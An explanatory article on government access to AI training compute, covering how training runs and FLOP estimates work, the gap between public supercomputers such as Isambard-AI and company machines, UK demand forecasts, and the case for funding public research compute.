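# Government access to AI training compute, for research and for oversight

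## What training compute is and what government access to it can mean

Training compute is the computing power that a developer uses to create an artificial intelligence (AI) model, as distinct from the computing power used later to run it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need so much training compute that few organisations outside the biggest technology companies can pay for it. Governments have responded by building and renting computers for researchers (through schemes such as the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource), setting up bodies that test models, and asking companies to report how much compute they use. "Government access to compute" can refer to any of these. They give a government very different things, so an argument for one often doesn't support another.

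### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is noise at first. Training software splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and feeds them to the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. The software compares the prediction with the real token and then, in the backward pass, works back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

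Apertus, an AI model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, is a convenient example because its developers published so much about how they made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the main run took around 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so the run would have taken a single chip nearly 700 years. The team used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time, and estimates that the whole run would take about 90 days on 4,096. Company runs are larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known run at roughly 75 times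 the size of the Swiss one.

The chips have to work as one machine. Apertus needed at least 32 of them just to fit in memory. Each chip handles a share of the same batch of text, and the chips must exchange their corrections before the next step can begin, so a slow cable or a broken part holds up all the others. On Alps something failed every few hours, and the engineers saved a copy of the model every 250 steps to restart from. Efficiency fell to 80% when they spread a fixed batch of text over 4,096 chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a team on the US supercomputer Aurora, using a different design of model, kept efficiency around 90% at 12,288 processor units. Four thousand chips scattered over forty universities are therefore much less useful for training a large model than the same number in one hall. Some of the largest companies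 have trained across several sites, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), but that takes fast connections between large clusters.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, puts the forward pass at about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass at about four. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two. By that estimate, the Apertus run used as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. One answer takes very little compute, but a popular service generates enough of them to use a lot. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference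 already took up most of the world's AI compute.

Inference also suits different hardware than training does. Small groups of chips can serve different users independently, and a chip's memory speed can matter more than its arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which has about a seventh of the raw computing power of the H100 but performs comparably on some inference work. A country can therefore have plenty of chips for running models but no machine suited to training a large one.

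### Estimating the size of a run

Developers state the size of a training run as a total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. EU law attaches duties to models above certain FLOP totals, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count them. In the annex, the Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two.

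One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Apertus this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Swiss team's estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. The formula holds for a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The largest model in the Aurora experiments has 220 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 22.

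The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × maximum speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in a real run, where it loses time waiting for memory and other chips. Training Apertus took 6 million GPU-hours, or 2.16 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The Alps chips contain Nvidia's H100 processor, for which the Commission assumes a maximum of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the run would have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. At 30%, the estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the result from the other method. At 50%, it is 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its strictest duties.

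Real runs vary more than that range suggests. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilisation of about 21%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, the H100 chips averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second, or 56% of their maximum. *Thomson* (2026) applied utilisation figures measured on its smaller model to the larger one, and got an estimate about 2.2 times what assuming 30% utilisation would have given. An outsider who knows only how many chips a company used, and for how long, can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a regulator that wants a firm number needs the developer's records.

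A count of training compute also needs a rule on what to include. The Commission counts the main run, later fine-tuning and any private synthetic data made for training, including samples the developer discarded. Compute used to train an older model also counts toward its successor. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss group made the 70-billion-parameter version by training the old model on 2 trillion more tokens. By the six-times formula, that adds about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a running total near 7.6 × 10²⁴ before the later stages of training. Safety tests do not count, nor do exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something. The official size of a run therefore understates the compute a laboratory needs to produce it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) presents estimates that separate research compute from training and inference.

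### Why advertised speeds mislead

Owners often announce a new machine with a figure in "AI exaFLOPS", where one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The figure usually refers to low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer bits to store each value. Pilz and colleagues compare this to writing "$15 billion" instead of giving the sum to the cent. Lower precision takes less memory and lets the chip calculate faster. Scientific simulation traditionally uses 64 bits per value, but AI training works with far fewer. It moved to 16 bits in the late 2010s, and by 2025 it seemed to be moving towards 8.

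Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the same type as Alps. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the machine's speed as over 21 exaFLOP per second at 8 bits and about a quarter of one exaFLOP per second at 64 bits. The larger figure is about 3,850 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly four times the 989 trillion that the Commission uses. Going from 16 bits to 8 explains one doubling. The other matches Nvidia's rating for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips values the developer has already set to zero. Ordinary training rarely uses this shortcut.

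At 16 bits the whole machine has a maximum of about 5.4 exaFLOP per second, and at 30% utilisation a real run would get about 1.6. The Apertus run would take less than four days at the advertised speed but about seven weeks at the realistic one, during which nobody else could use the machine. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues state the precision clearly, and a team that trains at 8 bits can recover part of the difference. Figures become misleading when someone compares an 8-bit figure for one machine with a 16-bit figure for another, or quotes a figure without its precision, as Pilz and colleagues found Chinese sources often did.

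### Five kinds of access and what they are for

Governments seek access to compute for two main purposes, research capacity and oversight. Research capacity is the ability of people outside the leading companies to do important AI research, whether by training models, studying how they work or checking companies' claims about them. Oversight is a government's ability to know what powerful models companies are training, test them and act on the results.

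A government that owns machines mainly gains research capacity. It buys a supercomputer, or funds a university or agency to run one, and can then decide which jobs run and when. This control helped in training Apertus, for which the Swiss centre set aside part of Alps for large jobs, kept spare chips ready for breakdowns, and postponed updates that might have disrupted the run. An owner can also reserve time for safety work. It must pay for power and staff, however, and its chips age quickly.

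A government can instead pay for others to use machines it does not own, through grants or cloud credits, which are vouchers for time on a company's computers. This also supports research capacity, but the government has no machine left when the money runs out. *EngGPT2* prices its 250,000 GPU-hours at €2 each, or €500,000. At that rate, the Apertus run would cost €12 million, which is probably an underestimate because Alps has newer chips. Sastry and colleagues note that credits are easier to set up than a public facility but can strengthen the largest cloud companies.

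A government can use compute for oversight by testing models. Testing is largely inference, so it needs far fewer chips than training the same model did. Testing a private model also requires model access, meaning the developer's permission to test it. Compute alone is enough only for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download.

Governments can also oversee private training runs by learning about them from developers, which requires almost no compute. EU law now requires companies to report when they are training, or plan to train, a model above a certain size. A government can go further and limit a run by refusing a licence, capping the run's size or keeping chips from the developer. Sastry and colleagues call the power to learn about runs visibility and the power to limit them enforcement. They treat owning and subsidising machines as a separate category, allocation.

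The two purposes overlap. A testing body can run its work on a public supercomputer, and academics with enough compute can catch errors that officials miss. But research access helps oversight more than oversight helps research, since a duty to report doesn't give universities any compute.

### Hard cases

Suppose a government leases public land to a company, which builds an AI data centre there. Politicians may well call the result "sovereign compute", a phrase that Sastry and colleagues observe can refer to a machine's location or its owner. Neither determines who uses the machine, because customers can rent most such machines from anywhere. The lease alone gives the government rent and a landlord's rights, but none of the five kinds of access. Particular clauses can add access. If the company must reserve hours for researchers, the government is in effect paying for others' use with land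 instead of money. If the company must disclose large training jobs, the government is told about them, and a clause that lets the government halt a job gives it a power to limit.

Donated cloud credits are harder to classify. When a company gives credits to a government programme, the government neither owns the machines nor pays for the time, so on a strict definition this is not public compute. It still belongs in the same category as paying for others' use, because officials decide which researchers get the hours and for what. But the government depends on the donor, which chooses the chips and the conditions and can decline to renew. If the company gives the credits directly to a professor, the government has no access.

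A regulator may receive a report on a model's training compute but be unable to run the model. The report helps it decide which developers deserve attention and when. But training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues stress, and the reported figure may be off by 30%. To test the model, the regulator would need access to it, enough chips to run it and people who know what to look for. The report alone also doesn't allow the regulator to stop anything. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to notify it, but a company that notifies on time has met that duty and can carry on training.

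## How far public computing lags behind the AI companies

Public computing has fallen behind the AI companies, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The common ones are the public sector's share of all AI compute, the size of its largest single machine, the compute each researcher can use, and the share of notable models that come from outside industry. One can improve without the others. A government that buys fifty small clusters raises its share of compute but still can't train a large model. If it instead buys one enormous machine and divides the time among a thousand projects, it narrows the gap in machine size, but each researcher gets only a few chips.

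### The share of all AI compute

Companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. These figures come from Pilz and colleagues, who built a dataset of about 500 machines because no full register existed. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, depends on owners volunteering their results, so it leaves out many company machines.

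The team searched the web, company announcements and existing lists, and looked up each machine's chips, owner and location by hand. A machine qualified if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to AI training, and was at least 1% as fast as the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. They estimated its speed by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised maximum speed, excluding the speedup from sparsity that inflates many official figures.

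The team estimates that its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but it may well overstate the public sector's share. Public supercomputer centres usually publish what they own, whereas Google, for example, says little about where it installs the chips it designs. If the dataset already included every public machine, the public share of all AI compute would be 2–4% instead of nearly 20%. That is an extreme case, because the 1% cut-off also excludes many small university clusters, but the true share could still be well below 20%.

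Later data support the dataset's geographic breakdown. Pilz and colleagues placed about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, used Epoch AI's later tracking of chip imports to put the two countries' shares of compute that has arrived since 2022 at 72% and about 10%. Import records don't show whether a company or a government bought the chips, so they can't confirm the split between public and private. They do suggest that European governments face a geographic gap as well as a public-private one, since most of the private machines are in the United States.

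Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public clusters grew quickly, at 1.8 times a year, but that of private clusters grew 2.7 times a year. Newer figures cover only the world total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts its growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the world total will also approach 2.5 times a year. Public compute, if it still grew 1.8 times a year, would then lose more than a quarter of its share of the total every year.

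Government plans look less ambitious beside these rates. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the UK intends to make its AI Research Resource (AIRR) 20 times larger by 2030 than it was in 2025. That is also growth of about 1.8 times a year. A world total growing 2.5 times a year would increase almost a hundredfold over those five years.

But a falling share doesn't prove that researchers are short of compute. Companies bought many of their machines to serve a growing number of customers, and a government doesn't need to match that capacity. The share is a better measure of who controls the world's AI compute than of what research is possible.

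### The largest single machine

The size of the biggest machine matters more for training a large model, because the chips have to work together. In 2019 the fastest AI supercomputer was Summit, which had 27,648 chips and belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, that its hardware cost $7 billion, and that it needed about 300 megawatts of power.

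Pilz and colleagues also found that the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, while that of the leading public machines grew 1.9 times. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years. However, measuring from Summit's period exaggerates how far governments have fallen behind. Pilz and colleagues note that the big machines of that period mainly did scientific research, not large training runs. Governments led partly because few companies yet wanted such machines.

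Across the leading public and private machines, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and so did the performance of each chip. A government that replaced all its chips every year with the same number of the newest ones would therefore still have fallen behind. The hardware cost of a leading machine roughly doubled each year, and few public budgets grow that fast.

Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, is the faster of AIRR's first two supercomputers. Colossus has about 37 times as many chips as Isambard-AI's 5,448, and its maximum speed at 16 bits is higher by about the same factor. In 2025, companies were already planning much larger machines for 2026. Epoch AI's records list Colossus 2, for which xAI planned 550,000 newer chips, with an estimated speed about 250 times that of Isambard-AI. They also list sites in Texas and Georgia, each with about 300,000 chips planned for OpenAI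 and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimated some of these chip counts from the power supply and marked several plans as uncertain.

Isambard-AI nevertheless ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later, according to Salmon. Both rankings come from the Top500, which covers only machines whose owners chose to take part, so they are of little use for comparing Isambard-AI with the AI companies' machines.

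Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to 2030, when the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought the chips and the money could probably be found, but expected power to be the main constraint. Companies might respond by spreading training over several sites, which would make the largest single machine a less useful measure.

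### What Isambard-AI could train

Suppose the operators of Isambard-AI gave the whole machine to one project for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Take 5,400 working chips, the European Commission's figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each, and 40% utilisation, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range:

5,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about two and a half times the compute of the Swiss Apertus run, and the model would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. By the six-times formula, it is enough to train a dense model with about 185 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

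In practice many projects share the machine. An allocation of 1.4 million GPU-hours is equal to about 11 days of the whole machine:

1.4 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a third of the compute used in the Apertus run. It would be enough to train a dense model with about 22 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens.

These totals are hard to compare with company training runs because the leading companies usually keep their figures secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed a partial figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform*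 (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

The word "most" allows for some larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum LessWrong, assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, but this is a guess. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run by any company used about 75 times as much compute as Apertus, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these totals with the public ones and shows how long each run would take on Isambard-AI if the machine did nothing else.

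| Training compute | FLOP | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four H100 chips for a year | 5 × 10²² | 6.5 hours |
| An allocation of 1.4 million GPU-hours | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 11 days |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 37 days |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 90 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 18 months |
| Largest known run | about 5 × 10²⁶ | over 7 years |

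The 90-day run would reach about a sixth of the limit McCandlish gave and a thirtieth of the largest known run. The allocation would reach a fiftieth of that limit and roughly a 250th of the largest known run. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, could do the 90 days' work in about two and a half days at the same utilisation.

Reasonable changes to the assumptions don't affect this result much. At 30% utilisation the 90-day total falls to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% it rises to 2.1 × 10²⁵. Training at 8 bits could raise it further, while breakdowns would lower it. The least realistic assumption is that one project would get the entire machine for three months.

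A sixth is a surprisingly small gap given how much more compute the companies have, but a single training run uses only a small part of that compute. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost €140 million at the €2 an hour that EngGPT2's developers assumed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The run would have cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The UK's £250 million investment in the first stage of AIRR would have covered about three days of that quarter's spending.

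Much of the remaining money presumably goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments. A company can try many designs before committing to one and start again if a run goes badly. A public team that has waited for three months on a national machine probably gets one attempt.

The comparison also leaves out differences in how efficiently teams use compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, not just more compute, and said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a university team without those methods would get a weaker model from the same compute. More chips would not close that part of the gap, but publishing the methods might.

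### Compute per researcher

Most academics work with far less than any of this. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which academics working on AI typically had about four GPUs available at once, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s running all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP. At that rate, matching the Apertus run would take about 135 years, and the model would not fit in the four GPUs' memory.

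The survey describes the situation two years ago, and public schemes have grown since. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In the UK, Salmon counts 414 AIRR projects at 43 universities. These totals don't show how much compute each group received. If Isambard-AI ran without a break for a year and its operators divided the time equally among 414 projects, each would get about 115,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 13 chips running all year. That is about three times what the typical survey respondent had, but a project team would have to share it.

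In practice, computing time is not shared equally among universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Funding varies widely even within that group. Allen and Taufer compared 146 of these universities by whether their state qualifies for a federal programme to build research capacity. Median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in qualifying states and $14.9 million elsewhere. Research spending is only an indirect measure of access to chips, but a department with less money is less able to buy a cluster or pay someone to run it. An average for academia therefore combines researchers who have many more than four GPUs with others who have none.

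### The share of notable models

Epoch AI keeps a list of AI models it considers notable. In 2024, nearly 90% of them came from industry and none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer. This measure makes the gap look largest, but it is also the weakest evidence about compute. A university that produces no notable model may lack engineers or data as well as chips. Many academics don't want to build a large model. Some develop ideas on a small scale that companies later use on a large one, and a count of models doesn't include that work.

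Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, more than twice as fast as the leading public machines have improved. A laboratory with a fixed share of such a machine would have fallen behind even as the machine improved. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some leading models no longer need ever larger runs, so the compute required may be growing more slowly. Apertus shows that universities can still train a large model, at least with support from a national supercomputer centre.

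### How much compute the UK wants

How much public compute a country should buy depends on what its users would do with it, and can't be determined from the gap between governments and companies. The UK government commissioned Technopolis and London Economics to estimate demand up to 2035, according to the survey form for their *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*. Salmon reports that Technopolis puts current demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031.

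The starting figure of 33–40 billion hours is very hard to believe. It would keep about four million H100s busy all year, roughly twenty times as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. If they needed as much power per chip as Colossus, they would draw about 6 gigawatts. At €2 an hour, they would cost €66–80 billion a year, far more than the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending in late 2026.

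The baseline also fits badly with another result Salmon reports, that national programmes meet around 15% of current UK demand for advanced compute. If that means 15% of the hours, the programmes supply 5–6 billion hours a year. Isambard-AI can provide at most 48 million, so they would need more than a hundred machines of its size, and AIRR began with two. Either the baseline is much too high, or the 15% refers to something else, such as the proportion of users. The baseline might also include work that people would like to do but currently can't, in which case it doesn't measure present use.

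techUK's *Call for input* invited anyone who used, or expected to use, advanced computing for AI in the UK to respond to the study's survey. Technopolis notes that the answers probably over-represent people who already use national facilities, which would make those facilities look more important than they are. Respondents also knew that the results would help shape future provision, so they had some reason to give high estimates of their needs.

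The predicted growth is more plausible than the baseline. It is about a thirtyfold rise in five years, or a doubling every year, which is slower than world AI capacity has grown recently. But the UK government expected demand to grow only 5.7 times by 2035, according to a press release for its compute strategy. These forecasts are too far apart to determine how large a public machine should be.

Almost half of the users Technopolis surveyed worked on local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities provided just under a third of academics' overall usage. Technopolis also searched five years of research publications for signs of growing AI use and found the fastest growth in the arts and humanities, at over 200%. Such a high percentage can reflect a low starting point, but it suggests that many new users will have modest needs and work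 in many different subjects. They would gain more from easy access to a few chips than from a machine that could match a company's largest training run.

Actual use supports a more cautious view of the shortage than the forecasts do. Salmon reports that AIRR had enough capacity for demand during its first phase, but evaluators saw early signs of strain as the government began giving computing time to start-ups too. Records of queues and of good proposals rejected for lack of capacity would measure any shortage more reliably than a forecast that starts from four million chips.

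## The case for giving researchers more compute

A gap between companies and universities doesn't by itself give a government a reason to spend money on compute. The case for public research compute depends on four premises:

1. Some valuable research needs more compute than universities have.
2. Companies won't do enough of that research, or won't publish it.
3. Public compute would reach people who are able to do it.
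4. The benefits would exceed the cost.

The argument depends on all four. For example, buying chips for universities won't help much if they can't hire people who know how to train large models.

### Some research needs more compute than universities have

If a shortage of compute holds researchers back, those with more compute should publish more or better work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. The papers came from the 34,828 that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The team used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to search each paper for the number and type of GPUs used. Only about 17% of the papers gave the number of GPUs, so the team also surveyed 229 lead authors about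 312 papers.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers about training a model from scratch used significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running an existing one, but they made up only 13% of papers. An institution's number of GPUs correlated modestly with how often other researchers cited its papers. Computing speed, which also depends on how good the chips are, correlated more strongly with citations.

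These correlations don't show that compute causes success. A rich laboratory can buy more chips, but it can also hire better-known researchers and more staff. Success can also lead to more compute, since people with a record of successful papers find it easier to raise money for chips. The most useful comparison in the study is between accepted and rejected papers, but only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejections. The rejected papers there had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. Hao and colleagues still conclude that more GPU power makes publication at a top conference more likely, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

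The GPU counts are also rough. For 140 papers, the team had a count from both the paper and its author. In 46% of these cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, possibly because some experiments were left out of the final version, and in 15% the author reported fewer.

The papers' median of four GPUs may reflect what researchers had rather than what they needed, since the survey that Allen and Taufer cite found that academics typically had about four available. Published papers also leave out projects that nobody attempted for lack of chips. Public schemes could produce better evidence. When a scheme ranks its applicants and gives compute to the top hundred, the applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar. If the successful ones go on to do much better work, compute is probably the reason.

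The main objection to this premise is that most AI research doesn't involve training a large model. In the publication study, 49% of papers dealt with running models and 36% with adapting them after their initial training. Researchers most often used Llama, a model family whose weights (parameters) Meta lets anyone download. A university that works with an open-weight model gets the result of a training run it could not have afforded.

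But large open-weight models need a lot of hardware even to run. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so loading it would take at least 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This applies even to a mixture-of-experts model, because all its parameters normally have to be in memory. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out that a model can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, who lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to operate it.

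Results from small experiments also may not hold for larger models. The organisers of COLM, another of the eight conferences, acknowledge this in their advice to reviewers, which Hao and colleagues reproduce. The organisers ask reviewers to accept the risk, because few authors have large-scale compute and excluding the rest would stifle innovation. That is a sensible policy for a conference, but someone else then has to find out which results do not hold at larger scale.

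A different objection is that people and data are scarcer than chips. In the survey, a typical project had four active contributors and lasted about four months. Four GPUs running throughout would provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, costing roughly €24,000 at the €2 an hour that EngGPT2's developers assumed. If employing each person costs €60,000 a year, four people working full-time would cost about €80,000, and even half-time they would cost more than the chips. Some of the datasets behind AI breakthroughs in science took decades to collect and curate, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025), which reports the views of scientists at a US workshop.

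For a typical project, another researcher may well be more useful than another four GPUs. The case for more compute is much more convincing for projects that train several models from scratch or experiment on the largest open-weight models. These projects are an important minority of AI research.

### Companies won't do or publish enough of it

Companies publish a lot of AI research. In the publication study, Google and Microsoft each produced more papers than any university, although academia as a whole produced 4,851 papers and industry 1,425. The case for giving other researchers more compute therefore has to rest on the kinds of research that companies are less likely to fund or publish. A company has less reason to pay for work that mainly benefits others, and it may not want to publish results that help competitors or make its own products look bad.

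Safety research and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, are the usual examples. Anyone with an account can find out whether a company's model gives dangerous advice by asking it questions. But to find out how the model arrived at an answer, a researcher has to read the numbers inside it while it works, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the weights, as does a full test of whether someone could remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

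Other questions require training more than one model. To learn how a training choice affects a model, a researcher needs at least two models that differ only in that choice, and preferably more, because chance also affects each run. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether removing text related to biological weapons from the training data would make an open-weight model safer. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps of further training, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

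Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens. The six-times formula gives the compute:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

At the 558 trillion FLOP per second that each chip averaged, this comes to about 11,300 GPU-hours. Four H100s would take about four months to train one model and two years to train six. All of Isambard-AI could train one in about two hours. Research like this is out of reach for a typical academic group, but it needs only a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model. If the 414 UK projects shared Isambard-AI equally, each could train about ten such models a year.

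The example also shows the limits of public compute. A result for a model with 6.9 billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger, and more chips won't give outsiders the weights of a company's private model. Companies also have good commercial reasons to study safety, since customers want models they can trust. Ferguson and colleagues compare AI to the steam engine, which worked before scientists understood it but reached its full potential only after fundamental research into thermodynamics. Companies will probably do some of the equivalent research on AI.

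The case for giving researchers more compute is strongest for work that needs independence, such as checking a company's claims about its own models. Even if a company published everything, outsiders could not tell whether it had looked hard enough for problems. The case is weaker for general improvements in AI methods, which companies work hard on and often publish.

### Public compute would reach people who can use it

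The simplest way to avoid wasting compute is to give it to people who have already used a lot of it. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a 2025 call for projects on Isambard-AI, required applicants to have used GPUs for frontier AI research and to show that their progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". They also had to propose a project that was ambitious or would be impossible without the machine.

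These criteria directly address the worry about skills, but they favour people who already had access to chips, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of helping those who lack them. A talented researcher at a university with no cluster can't demonstrate experience with one. To reach that person, a programme has to offer small starter allocations and staff who can help, and accept that some computing time will be wasted. The scientists at the US workshop wanted compute as part of a larger package that included software, data archives and jobs for researchers who know both AI and another science.

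Some researchers can make good use of a large public machine. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project that uses simulations on Isambard-AI to fill in the parts of cells that microscope images can't show. One simulation would take about 50 years on a standard research computer. Another team, from Manchester and University College London, used the machine to test whether general forecasting models work on financial markets.

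The university hosts Isambard-AI and picked these examples, so they show what is possible but not what is typical. A team without Isambard-AI could also have rented a commercial cluster, so the price of renting one would be a fairer comparison than the 50 years. Wider evidence from the first evaluation of AIRR is encouraging but weak. Salmon reports that about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, but the users were judging their own work and might have produced some of it anyway.

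Even if the compute reaches the right people, they may not stay in public research. Ferguson and colleagues credit publicly funded research and training with producing the workforce that made the United States a centre for AI companies. Supplying companies with skilled workers is a success for a finance ministry, but it is partly a loss for anyone who wants a strong body of independent researchers, because the people best placed to check the companies' work often end up employed by them.

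### The benefits would exceed the cost

A study of the UK's investments in AI compute gives a central estimate of £6 in return for every £1 of public spending. Salmon, who reports the figure, doesn't say what period it covers or what it assumes would have happened without the spending. The study appeared alongside London Economics' evaluation of AIRR. It probably came out of a contract under which the government paid the same consultancy £214,422.50 to develop a framework for quantifying the benefits of AI compute (Contracts Finder, 2025).

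A similar study shows how economists calculate such a ratio. London Economics (2026) estimated the return on ARCHER2, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that researchers use mainly for scientific simulation, over its planned five-year lifetime. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*, the benefits came to more than £4.2 billion, against £100 million to build the machine and £400 million in research funding, for a return of £8.30 per £1.

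About £3.7 billion of the benefit comes from academic research. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, this covers research that companies put to commercial use and the further private research it encourages. The remaining £517 million comes from spin-out companies, new products and trained staff who move into industry. The academic research benefit is larger but harder to observe, because analysts can count spin-out companies but have to model how much a published paper eventually adds to the economy.

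The ratio also depends heavily on which costs are counted. Four-fifths of the spending on ARCHER2 was research funding, so the £8.30 per £1 is mainly a return on research that used the machine. Dividing the same benefits by the cost of building the machine alone would give £42 per £1, which would be misleading because the machine produces no benefits without researchers.

The return on public money should include only benefits that would not have happened without the spending. If ARCHER2 had not existed, some of its users would have rented cloud computers, worked with colleagues abroad or chosen projects that needed less compute. If half the benefits behind the £6 estimate would have happened anyway, and the estimate doesn't already allow for this, the return falls to £3.

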